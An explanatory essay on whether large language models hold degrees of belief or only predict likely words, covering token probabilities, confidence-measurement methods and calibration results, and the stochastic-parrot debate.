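# Do language models have degrees of belief, or do they only predict likely words?

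## Word probabilities and degrees of belief

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People often ask them questions that nobody can answer for certain, and the replies often use words like "probably" and "unlikely".

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about tomorrow's weather in Manchester, and it replies that rain is "likely". If a human forecaster said this, the word would express a degree of belief. She would think rain more probable than not, and she would carry an umbrella. The chatbot's model computed a probability before it produced the word "likely", but this was the probability of that word coming next in the text, not the probability of rain. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether the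 model also holds rain itself to be likely.

### From a text to the next word

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the text "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next token, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is added, the model then assigns 0.77 to "the". Chatbots produce every reply by repeating this process.

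Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the computation inside each step. The network turns every token of the text into a long list of numbers, in such a way that tokens which occur in similar surroundings get similar lists. A stack of layers then revises each list in the light of the other tokens. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. From the last of them it derives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a final formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

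$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score of token $k$, $N$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting the person running the model can choose. The exponential makes every term positive and keeps the tokens in the same order, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can continue the text "Rain tomorrow is" with only three tokens, and it gives "likely" a score of 2, "possible" 1 and "unlikely" 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of "likely" rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at a temperature of 2, although what the model has learned stays the same. Anyone who infers a model's confidence from its output therefore has to specify the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest 1, the usual value during training, as the least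 arbitrary choice. They raise the same worry about sampling. Many programs draw only from the few most probable tokens, which makes a model's answers look more uniform than its probabilities are.

The scores are useless before training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that the token that came next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of 0.82, while a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so the penalty is large when the model assigned the true token almost no probability. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn a lot from such training. Predicting the end of "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and predicting the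 end of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about literature.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. Given a question, it continues the document, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then usually on human ratings or on answers that a program can check. Our picnic planner is almost certainly using a post-trained model. Pretraining favours probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in text, but training on ratings favours whatever response the raters like, so the resulting probabilities need not match any frequency.

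### A credence is about a proposition

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident that something is the case has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences are supposed to fit together, so that someone with 0.8 in rain has 0.2 in no rain. They are also supposed to guide action. A simple version of that link says that a person with a credence of 0.8 in rain should find it acceptable to pay up to $80 for a bet that returns $100 if it rains. (People who hate betting are an obvious exception.)

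What a credence is *about* is a proposition, something true or false that one can put in many different words. A model's output probability belongs to one particular string of tokens. The gap between the two shows up in very easy questions. Suppose a model receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and could give five different replies, with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability of the reply | Probability of its meaning |
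|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | Canberra: 0.90 |
| It's Canberra | 0.25 | |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.20 | |
| Sydney | 0.07 | Sydney: 0.10 |
| It's Sydney | 0.03 | |

The probability of a multi-token reply is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. "It's" opens the reply with a probability of 0.28 and "Canberra" follows it with a probability of 0.89, so "It's Canberra" has a probability of 0.25. Most of the uncertainty is about phrasing, but someone who looked only at the probability of "Canberra" as the first token, 0.45, would conclude that the model was unsure of Australia's capital. The different wordings express the same proposition, that Canberra is the capital, and a person has one credence in it however she would word her answer.

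Adding up the probabilities of the strings that share a meaning gives 0.90, which is a better candidate for the model's degree of belief. But it is still only the probability that the model will write something that means "Canberra". If the question is put to a character in a story, a schoolboy who gets every capital wrong, "Sydney" may well become the most probable reply, though what the model has learned about Australia is presumably the same. Inferring credences from output probabilities therefore requires a further principle, and Keeling and Street argue that the obvious ones fail.

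### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

Researchers already estimate models' confidence, though philosophers have not settled whether models have degrees of belief. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) alone compares 27 methods of doing so. Sixteen need the model's internal numbers, so they work only on models whose developers release those numbers. The other eleven need only the text that the model produces. Nearly all methods in use belong to one of four families.

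The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or as a phrase from a scale that runs from "very low" to "very high". This verbal confidence is easy to obtain, but it changes easily with context. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six post-trained models a question with an answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was right. The percentages averaged 18 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when it appeared as the user's suggestion, even though the wording was identical.

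One can also ask the original question many times and count. If 95 of 100 replies name David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club*, the confidence is about 95%. With free-form replies the counting runs into the Canberra problem, and Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a way round it. They sample a set of answers, then use a second, smaller model to judge for each pair whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Answers that imply each other go into one group. The spread over the groups is the semantic entropy:

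$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the total probability of the answers with meaning $c$. If every answer means the same, the result is 0, and it grows as the meanings multiply. In the Australian example the entropy over the five strings is 1.32, and over the two meanings it is 0.33.

Grouping answers takes judgement. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked a model when a broadcaster had launched its digital service. Their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so it indicated uncertainty where there was hardly any. A deeper limit is that agreement measures only consistency. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a model that has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time has a semantic entropy of zero.

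When researchers have access to a model's output probabilities, they can read them directly instead of sampling answers. They set a multiple-choice question and take the probability of the letter "B", or they show the model a statement, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "True". Restricting the reply to a single token avoids most of the problems caused by varied phrasing, but it works only for questions that fit the format.

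The remaining family of methods uses the model's activations before there is any output. Researchers train a probe, a simple predictor, to estimate some property from these activations. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), for example, estimates the semantic entropy that sampling would have given.

These methods can give conflicting results, although people who write about "the model's confidence" often assume that they all measure the same quantity. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares verbal confidence, agreement among ten samples, and probes in five small Qwen2.5 models answering trivia and mathematics questions. Agreement and probes were moderately correlated in most of the tests, but verbal confidence was almost unrelated to either (a rank correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement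 in order). Verbal confidence also varied with the format in which the models expressed it, which was a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, or a decision to answer or pass when a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. The correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 stated 90 or more, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed on the question when points were at stake. Larger models may be more consistent than these small ones from a single family, but a figure for a model's confidence still means little unless one knows how the researcher obtained it.

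### Calibration and discrimination

Confidences can be checked against right and wrong answers in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right, so 80% of the answers held at 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table shows ten answers, six of them right, with the confidence that two imaginary models assign to each.

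| Answer | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | right | 60% | 90% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 50% |
| 7 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 50% |
| **Expected calibration error** | | **0** | **0.20** |
| **AUROC** | | **0.5** | **0.92** |

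The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $n$ the number of all answers. Model A has one group, with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, so its error is 0. Model B has a group of five at 90% that are all right, a gap of 0.1, and a group of five at 50% of which one is right, a gap of 0.3. The average is 0.20.

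The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Every comparison is a tie for Model A, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. Model B's AUROC is 0.92.

So Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help us decide which of its answers to trust. It resembles a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning, and no rescaling could produce a ranking of its answers. Model B's fault is easier to repair, since someone who has watched it for a while can read its 90% as "certain" and its 50% as "one in five". Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) routinely make this kind of correction in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.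 They rescale a model's scores with a suitable temperature until confidence matches accuracy, which leaves the ranking of the answers, and hence the AUROC, unchanged.

Real measurements show the same split between calibration and discrimination. On the 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every kind of measurement, verbal confidence, after rescaling, was better calibrated than agreement among samples, with an ECE of 0.03 against 0.07. It achieved this by staying close to the overall success rate of 28%, much as Model A does, and agreement among samples was twice as good at sorting the questions into easier and harder ones. Farquhar and colleagues judged their method, semantic entropy, by discrimination. They report an AUROC of 0.79 for picking out wrong answers, averaged over 30 pairings of model and task, against 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning.

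Base and post-trained models differ most visibly in their calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave both versions of six models the same multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the four answer letters.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
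| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In all six pairs, post-training made the model's answers more accurate but its probabilities less reliable. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues found a similar pattern for open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They measured a model's confidence as the share of its sampled answers that had the most common meaning. Base models that answered immediately were nearly always well calibrated, while many post-trained models were overconfident.

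Studies disagree on whether asking a post-trained model to state its confidence as a number avoids this damage. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite. For the larger Llama model, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.41 when they asked for percentages. However, they asked about each of the four options in turn, including the wrong ones. A model that gives every option a high percentage will do badly on this test even if its confidence in its first choice is reasonable.

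### Chance and ignorance

A probability of 0.5 can express two kinds of uncertainty. A person about to toss a fair coin gives heads 0.5 and cannot do better, because the outcome is not yet settled. A person asked whether Ouagadougou has more inhabitants than Bamako may also say 0.5, but she could look up the answer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second, which comes from missing information, epistemic. The chatbot's "likely" may reflect both, because the atmosphere is partly unpredictable and the model may not have this evening's forecast.

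A model's output probability does not show which kind of uncertainty produced it. A model can assign 0.5 to "heads" because a coin toss is random, and 0.5 to "yes" because it does not know the answer to a question. Probability can also be spread out because a request has many good answers. A model asked to name a fruit may divide its probability among many fruits, which does not mean it lacks knowledge of fruit.

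In principle, one could isolate the epistemic part by measuring how much many models that fit the same training data differ. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) sets out the mathematics for doing so over meanings, but describes the epistemic part as particularly hard to estimate for networks with billions of parameters. That scheme counts the semantic entropy of a single model as aleatoric, which can mislead because the word suggests chance. Farquhar and colleagues' example of high semantic entropy is a model that gives different molecular targets for the cancer drug sotorasib at different times, though what the drug binds to is not a matter of chance. "Aleatoric" here describes the spread of one model's answers, whatever its cause, and most people would call the spread in this example ignorance.

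People who speak that way assume that a model can be ignorant or informed. There are three positions on whether it can. The first is that language models only predict words, so the "likely" in the weather reply reproduces how people write about rain and expresses no view about it. The second is that learning to predict text well produces degrees of belief about the world, or something that functions like them. The third is that neither claim is justified until someone has said what a degree of belief in a machine would be.

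## The view that language models only predict words

The best-known defender of this view is Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". This is a claim about what is possible in principle, so if the argument works, no larger model or better test score can overturn it, as long as the training consists only of text.

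### Form and meaning

The argument starts from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's idea that a language is a system of signs, each of which pairs a form with a meaning. The form is the observable part, such as ink on a page, sounds, or the bytes of a text file. Meaning has two layers. The conventional meaning of an expression (Bender also calls it the standing meaning) is what anyone who knows the grammar and vocabulary can work out. The communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across on a particular occasion, and it usually concerns something outside language.

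Bender illustrates the difference with an example about an umbrella in her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026). One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A second person says yes. By convention, "yes" only affirms whatever was asked, but here it commits the second person to the claim that it is raining. The first person concludes that the second recommends taking an umbrella, and the second protests, "I didn't say that." The first person has to reason about what the second knows and wants, both to understand "yes" as a claim about the weather and to infer the supposed advice from that claim.

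The second premise is that a language model learns by predicting strings, so form is its only input, and the third is that form alone carries no information about the writer's intent. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Rain is likely in Leeds on Tuesday". Training penalizes the model equally for giving "likely" a low probability whether Leeds flooded on Tuesday or stayed dry, and whether the writer had studied satellite pictures or was making up dialogue for a novel. If all three premises hold, a model can learn which forms go together but nothing about what people use them to say.

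Children seem to be a counterexample, since they also learn a language from hearing it. Bender replies that they learn it from other people, and notes in a lecture for doctors that exposure through television or radio alone is not enough. A child who hears "rain" is often at a window with an adult looking at the same rain, and so can guess what the adult is talking about.

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's first two premises for a base model trained only on text, but people disagree about the last. Suppose one newspaper prints a weather forecast for Leeds and Wednesday's newspaper reports that the city's streets were under water. A model that predicts both newspapers well has to learn some connection between forecasts and floods. A critic of the argument would regard this connection as second-hand information about the weather, while Bender and Koller would call it another pattern in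 linguistic form.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller defend the last premise with a thought experiment. Two people live on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and has never come across a tree, but it is very good at finding patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict what each islander will send. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place.

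The octopus handles small talk well. Then the islander invents a catapult and asks her friend about it. The octopus may still pass as the friend by offering general praise, which fits most news. Later a bear attacks the islander, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. A stock phrase is useless here, and the octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that it had learned only patterns in form. The earlier conversations made sense because the islander interpreted the replies as coming from her friend.

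The story extends to uncertainty. Suppose the islanders have asked each other for years whether a storm is coming. The octopus notices that "probably" tends to follow reports of dark cloud in the west, and that "I doubt it" tends to follow reports of a clear sunset. When the islander next mentions dark cloud and asks about a storm, the octopus sends "probably". If storms followed 70% of the friend's "probablys", they will follow about 70% of the octopus's too, because it uses the word on the same occasions. Its forecasts are therefore as well calibrated as the friend's. But the friend was unsure about a storm, and would have tied down his roof. The octopus has no roof to protect and has never experienced weather, so on Bender and Koller's view it knows only when a certain signal comes down the cable and cannot be unsure about a storm.

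Good calibration doesn't refute this view, since a model could in principle copy it from the people who wrote its training text. But the base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had confidence that matched their own accuracy on exam questions fairly closely. They can't have copied that match, because no writer shared a particular model's gaps in knowledge. A defender of the view has to say instead that training fits a model's word probabilities to word frequencies, and that the letter of an exam answer is another word.

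The octopus can at least be unsure what the next message will say. It might expect to hear tomorrow that a roof has blown off. Whether that expectation is about the roof or only about the message depends on how internal states come to refer to anything.

### Stochastic parrots

The view became famous through the phrase "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, is mostly about the energy that ever larger language models use and the biased and poorly documented text they are trained on. One passage describes a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning".

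The artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage line by line in *🎯🦜*. The passage opens with the claim that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. Applied to the chatbot's reply about Manchester, these three separate denials mean that nobody is trying to tell the user anything, that the word "likely" is not based on any model of Manchester's weather, and that no guess about the user's thoughts shaped the reply. The denial of a model of the world matters most for degrees of belief.

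The passage gives as its reason that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That looks false, since the internet consists largely of people doing just that. Salvaggio, who reads the paper sympathetically, replies that the data preserves the words people exchanged but not the intent behind them. He finds it harder to accept the claim that the generated text involves no model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry now tunes models to please an imagined reader, partly through human ratings.

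Bender told the magazine IEEE Spectrum in June 2026 that "stochastic parrots" had never been a label for all AI, only for language models that produce synthetic text, and that she had not meant it as an insult, according to a summary in AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*. In an essay the same year, Mitchell similarly excluded from the term the larger AI systems that companies build around language models. She added that "parroting" does not mean playing back stored text word for word.

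Bender's own position remains just as strong after both clarifications. She said in February, in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), that language models manipulate only form. In November, in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she added that readers imagine a mind behind the text because people draw on context and knowledge when they write, but that in this case there is no mind. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) even reject the words "answer" and "mistake" for what chatbots do. By that standard, the chatbot that wrote "likely" made no forecast, so a dry day in Manchester would not show that it was wrong.

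People who say that language models only predict words may mean either of two things. The surface-statistics claim is that everything a model does comes from regularities among tokens, such as which tokens follow or appear with others. The no-intent claim is that nobody means anything by a model's words, whatever goes on inside it. Experiments can test the surface-statistics claim, but they help much less with the no-intent claim, which depends on what it takes to mean something.

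### What a question asks for

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reached a similar view without relying on a theory of meaning. In *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), he imagines someone asking a model who first walked on the Moon and getting the reply "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the person has really asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, and it happens to answer the one about the Moon as well. On this view, the weather question likewise becomes a question about how a text containing it would continue. "Likely" is then a correct reply if such texts tend to continue that way, regardless of the weather in Manchester.

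The view that language models only predict words accurately describes what a base model computes, and it is a useful caution against loose talk about what models "know". It is less clear that the view rules out knowledge. A nervous pupil answering a question about the Moon landing may only be trying to say what the teacher will approve of, but the pupil's best way to do that is to remember who walked on the Moon.

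Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), draw a distinction that makes part of this dispute measurable. Formal linguistic competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, an understanding of the situation and some understanding of other people. In humans the two rely on partly different brain systems, and some people with severe language loss can still do arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had come close to human level in formal competence, while their functional competence remained uneven.

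Formal competence with "probably" means putting the word in the right place in a sentence, while functional competence means using it when the evidence makes something probable and no longer using it when the evidence changes. A fluent reply about rain is evidence only of formal competence. But base models' calibration on exam questions in medicine or law is hard to describe as a grammatical skill, so the "only predicts words" view cannot rest on the claim that models have mastered only form.

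### Does the training objective settle the matter?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that we can't infer what a model represents from how developers train it. They grant that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth. But representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text. For example, some internal grasp of physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured toads that caught more flies and so produced toads whose nerve cells respond to small, dark, moving things.

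They add that the parrot argument would also imply that humans understand nothing, since human thinking involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning too, and nobody accepts that conclusion. In their view, whether a system understands depends on the abilities it develops through training.

Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm intuition about what the octopus can represent, but they think the story underrates it. Scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see from patterns in their instrument readings, and a clever enough octopus could likewise ask what sort of world would produce the messages on its cable. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes and found that the networks' activations mirrored the structure of those processes. These processes are far simpler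 than the island in the story, so the result shows only that prediction *can* lead to representations of what produced the data.

Critics also object that Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems trained purely on text, while models such as GPT-4o and Gemini also learn from images. If the obstacle was the lack of sensory input, it limits text-only models rather than the method in general.

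Zhicheng Lin's *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) extends this to finished products. Lin argues that the phrase "stochastic parrots" correctly conveys that developers train base models to predict tokens, but that people who use it as a complete account confuse the training objective with the system a company sells. Such a system can run a search, add the results to the model's input and continue from there. If our chatbot looks up tonight's forecast before it writes "likely", a chain of causes connects the clouds to that word through satellites and meteorologists.

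Salvaggio argues that access to live data changes little at the level of meaning. A model connected to railway data can usefully confirm that a train has left, but the state of the train reaches the model as more text, and the model responds by producing text. On internal representations, he similarly argues that one may say a language model has a model of *its own* world, a closed system that reflects how people talk, but that this differs from the state of our world.

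Goldstein and Levinstein are right about the narrower point. "It was trained only to predict words, so it represents only words" is a bad inference, for the same reason that "evolution selects only for offspring, so animals represent only offspring" is. Defenders of the view can best answer by accepting that the model has internal structure and disputing what that structure is about. This position is very different from the claim that models learn only surface statistics, and it doesn't affect the claim that they have no intent.

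Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but they consider the case for full beliefs and desires undecided. On most theories, belief also requires stable dispositions to act, and they call the data on whether models have such dispositions inconclusive. They also list failures, including work in which models did badly on city maps and on variants of a well-known logic puzzle.

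### An experiment with invented languages

At least one prediction based on the surface-statistics claim now looks wrong. Bender and Koller suggested that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", but models have long been able to do such sums. A critic can still attribute the right answers to familiar patterns, since the internet is full of sums. A better test would use tasks where following familiar patterns gives the wrong answer.

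In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) built such tasks from invented languages. They described the rules of each language in plain English and gave no examples of correct output. They ran each task 50 times on each of five set-ups: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without its step-by-step "thinking" mode, OLMo 2, and a base version of Llama 3. They also searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

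One family of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might use these pairs only because they were in its prompt, so the researchers compared three conditions. In the first, they asked for an ordinary English story. In the second, they again asked for an ordinary story but listed the rare pairs in the prompt. In the third, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the output.

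| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, ordinary story | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| Llama 3 (base, unedited output) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Exposure alone had a small effect on the first three models, while the instruction had a very large one. For Llama, the researchers could not reliably distinguish the second condition from the third.

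Another task required models to add a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw" beside every main verb. A stricter version added that the extra verb must be unrelated in meaning to the first. Related verbs tend to appear near each other in English, so following this instruction means going against a strong pattern. Every model produced verb pairs that were less similar in meaning under the stricter rule.

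The hardest tasks required translating between two invented languages, with about 15 rules at once. In one of them, "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that only copies the ending gets the tense wrong. All five set-ups gave answers closer to the answer key than random strings were. Another version used mostly digits and punctuation, and its correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with thinking, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 with thinking sometimes matched an answer key exactly.

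Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns cannot explain these results, and that the models must have formed a more abstract representation of the instructions. They do not identify this representation or claim to have shown human-like understanding, or even reasoning. The paper covers the first half of a larger project, and because of a copying error, one condition had fewer prompt variants than planned.

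The result is convincing for the strongest models. A defender could widen "statistical patterns" to include abstract relations such as tense and kinship, but the claim would then be compatible with everything its critics say. The evidence is much weaker for Llama, the only base model in the test and the closest to a system that has learned only to predict. None of the tasks required a model to judge whether anything was true, and a model can put the right ending on an invented verb without having a view on a factual question such as the weather in Manchester.

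### Words that nobody means

None of this refutes the claim that language models have no intent to communicate. Zimmerman and colleagues measured whether outputs fitted instructions, and a system could pass all their tests without wanting to tell anyone anything. Some philosophers reply that words can have meaning without an intention behind them. Goldstein and Levinstein mention Mandelkern and Linzen's (2024) suggestion that a model's sentences may be meaningful because the model belongs to our linguistic community, whether or not it has a psychology. On that account, "likely" means the same in the chatbot's reply as in anyone else's, and the reply can be false.

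That would let the word keep its meaning, but it would not give the model a degree of belief. Goldstein and Levinstein separate the two issues with the example of a person who knows no French and reads French sentences aloud phonetically. It is debatable whether the sentences mean anything when she says them, but she has plenty of beliefs either way.

Bender's argument does not settle whether the model has credences. Even if nobody means anything by the chatbot's "likely", the model could still contain an estimate of the chance of rain. Someone who intends to tell others that rain is likely must have some view about rain, so a model without any degrees of belief could not have that intention. But having a credence does not require an intention to communicate. A woman who looks at the sky and silently picks up her umbrella has a credence about rain without intending to tell anyone anything.

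## The view that learning to predict produces degrees of belief

Some texts are hard to predict without knowing what they are about. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Williamson (2026) covers up one symbol on a page of a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry. Anyone used to reading mathematics can guess that the symbol names a point, but a reader needs to know some geometry and to have read the previous page to say which point. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at predicting the next token must have some sort of understanding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said much the same in 2023.

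The reasoning also applies to uncertain matters. A model that has to predict a day's diaries, cricket reports and flood warnings from Manchester would do better if it could estimate how likely rain was that day. People who hold this view argue that the training penalty favours accurate probabilities, that accurate probabilities often require estimates of things the text doesn't state, and that these estimates carry over into the model's answers.

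### Why the training penalty favours true probabilities

Take a large set of contexts that look alike to the model, and suppose that the next word is "rain" in a share $p$ of them. If the model gives "rain" a probability of $q$ every time, its average log loss (the negative-logarithm penalty of pretraining) is

$$L(q) = -p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

and the slope of this curve is

$$\frac{dL}{dq} = \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

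The slope is negative while $q$ is below $p$ and positive once $q$ is above it, so the penalty is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. If "rain" follows 70% of the time, a model that assigns it a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.611, and a model that assigns it 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.765. The second model's penalty is a little lower when "rain" follows (0.11 against 0.36) but much higher when it doesn't (2.30 against 1.20).

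A scoring rule is called proper if reporting the true probability gets the best expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a weather forecaster earned points equal to the probability she gave to whatever happened. If it rained on 70% of days, she would average 0.58 points a day by honestly forecasting a 70% chance of rain and 0.70 by always forecasting 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating.

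Using evidence also lowers a model's log loss. Suppose that half of the contexts mention dark clouds, and that "rain" follows 90% of those but only 50% of the others. A model that ignores the clouds and always gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated and has an average log loss of 0.611. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.9 when the context mentions dark clouds and 0.5 when it doesn't is also calibrated, but its average log loss is only 0.509.

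In practice, training stops well short of the lowest possible loss, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a reason to still expect rough calibration. If the texts to which a model gives a probability above some threshold make up 30% of its output but only 20% of what it should imitate, scaling down their probabilities would lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that scaling equals the gap, 0.1. A network flexible enough to make this simple correction should have made it during training. The argument covers a single threshold, so it supports a weaker claim about calibration than a low expected calibration error would.

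None of this requires the model to have opinions. A table of how often each English word follows each other word also has the lowest log loss possible for a table of its kind, but nobody thinks it has opinions about rain. Statisticians use proper scoring rules to get honest reports from people who already have degrees of belief, whereas pretraining uses one to shape a network that starts with none. Training also favours probabilities that match frequencies in text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier mathematical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is a statement that the source of the documents could produce, whether or not it is true.

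### Estimating what the text does not state

A word-count table cannot do what a good predictor sometimes has to do, which is to work out a hidden cause from its effects. Suppose someone has two coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. She picks one at random, tosses it repeatedly and writes down the results, and a model has to predict the next letter. After two heads, the probability that she picked the first coin is

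$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^2}{0.5\times 0.8^2+0.5\times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.32}{0.34} = 0.94$$

This is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. The probability of another head is lower, because even the first coin sometimes lands tails: 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76.

| Tosses so far | Probability that it is the first coin | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
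| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| HH | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| HHT | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The middle column is about the coin, which the text never mentions, and the last column is about the next token. If a network computes the last column from the middle one, it contains something that looks like a degree of belief about a thing in the world. But in this example each value in the middle column goes with exactly one value in the last, so a network could instead learn to compute the next-token probability directly from a count of heads and tails.

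A better test needs different beliefs that lead to the same prediction about the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeatedly prints a 0, then a 1, then either digit at random. A reader who joins at an unknown point and has seen nothing yet should assign probability 0.5 to the next digit being 0. A reader who has just seen "01" should assign the same probability, but knows that the next digit is the random one and that a 0 will follow it. The first reader doesn't know this. A predictor that treated the two situations as the same would predict the next digit equally well but do worse on the one after it.

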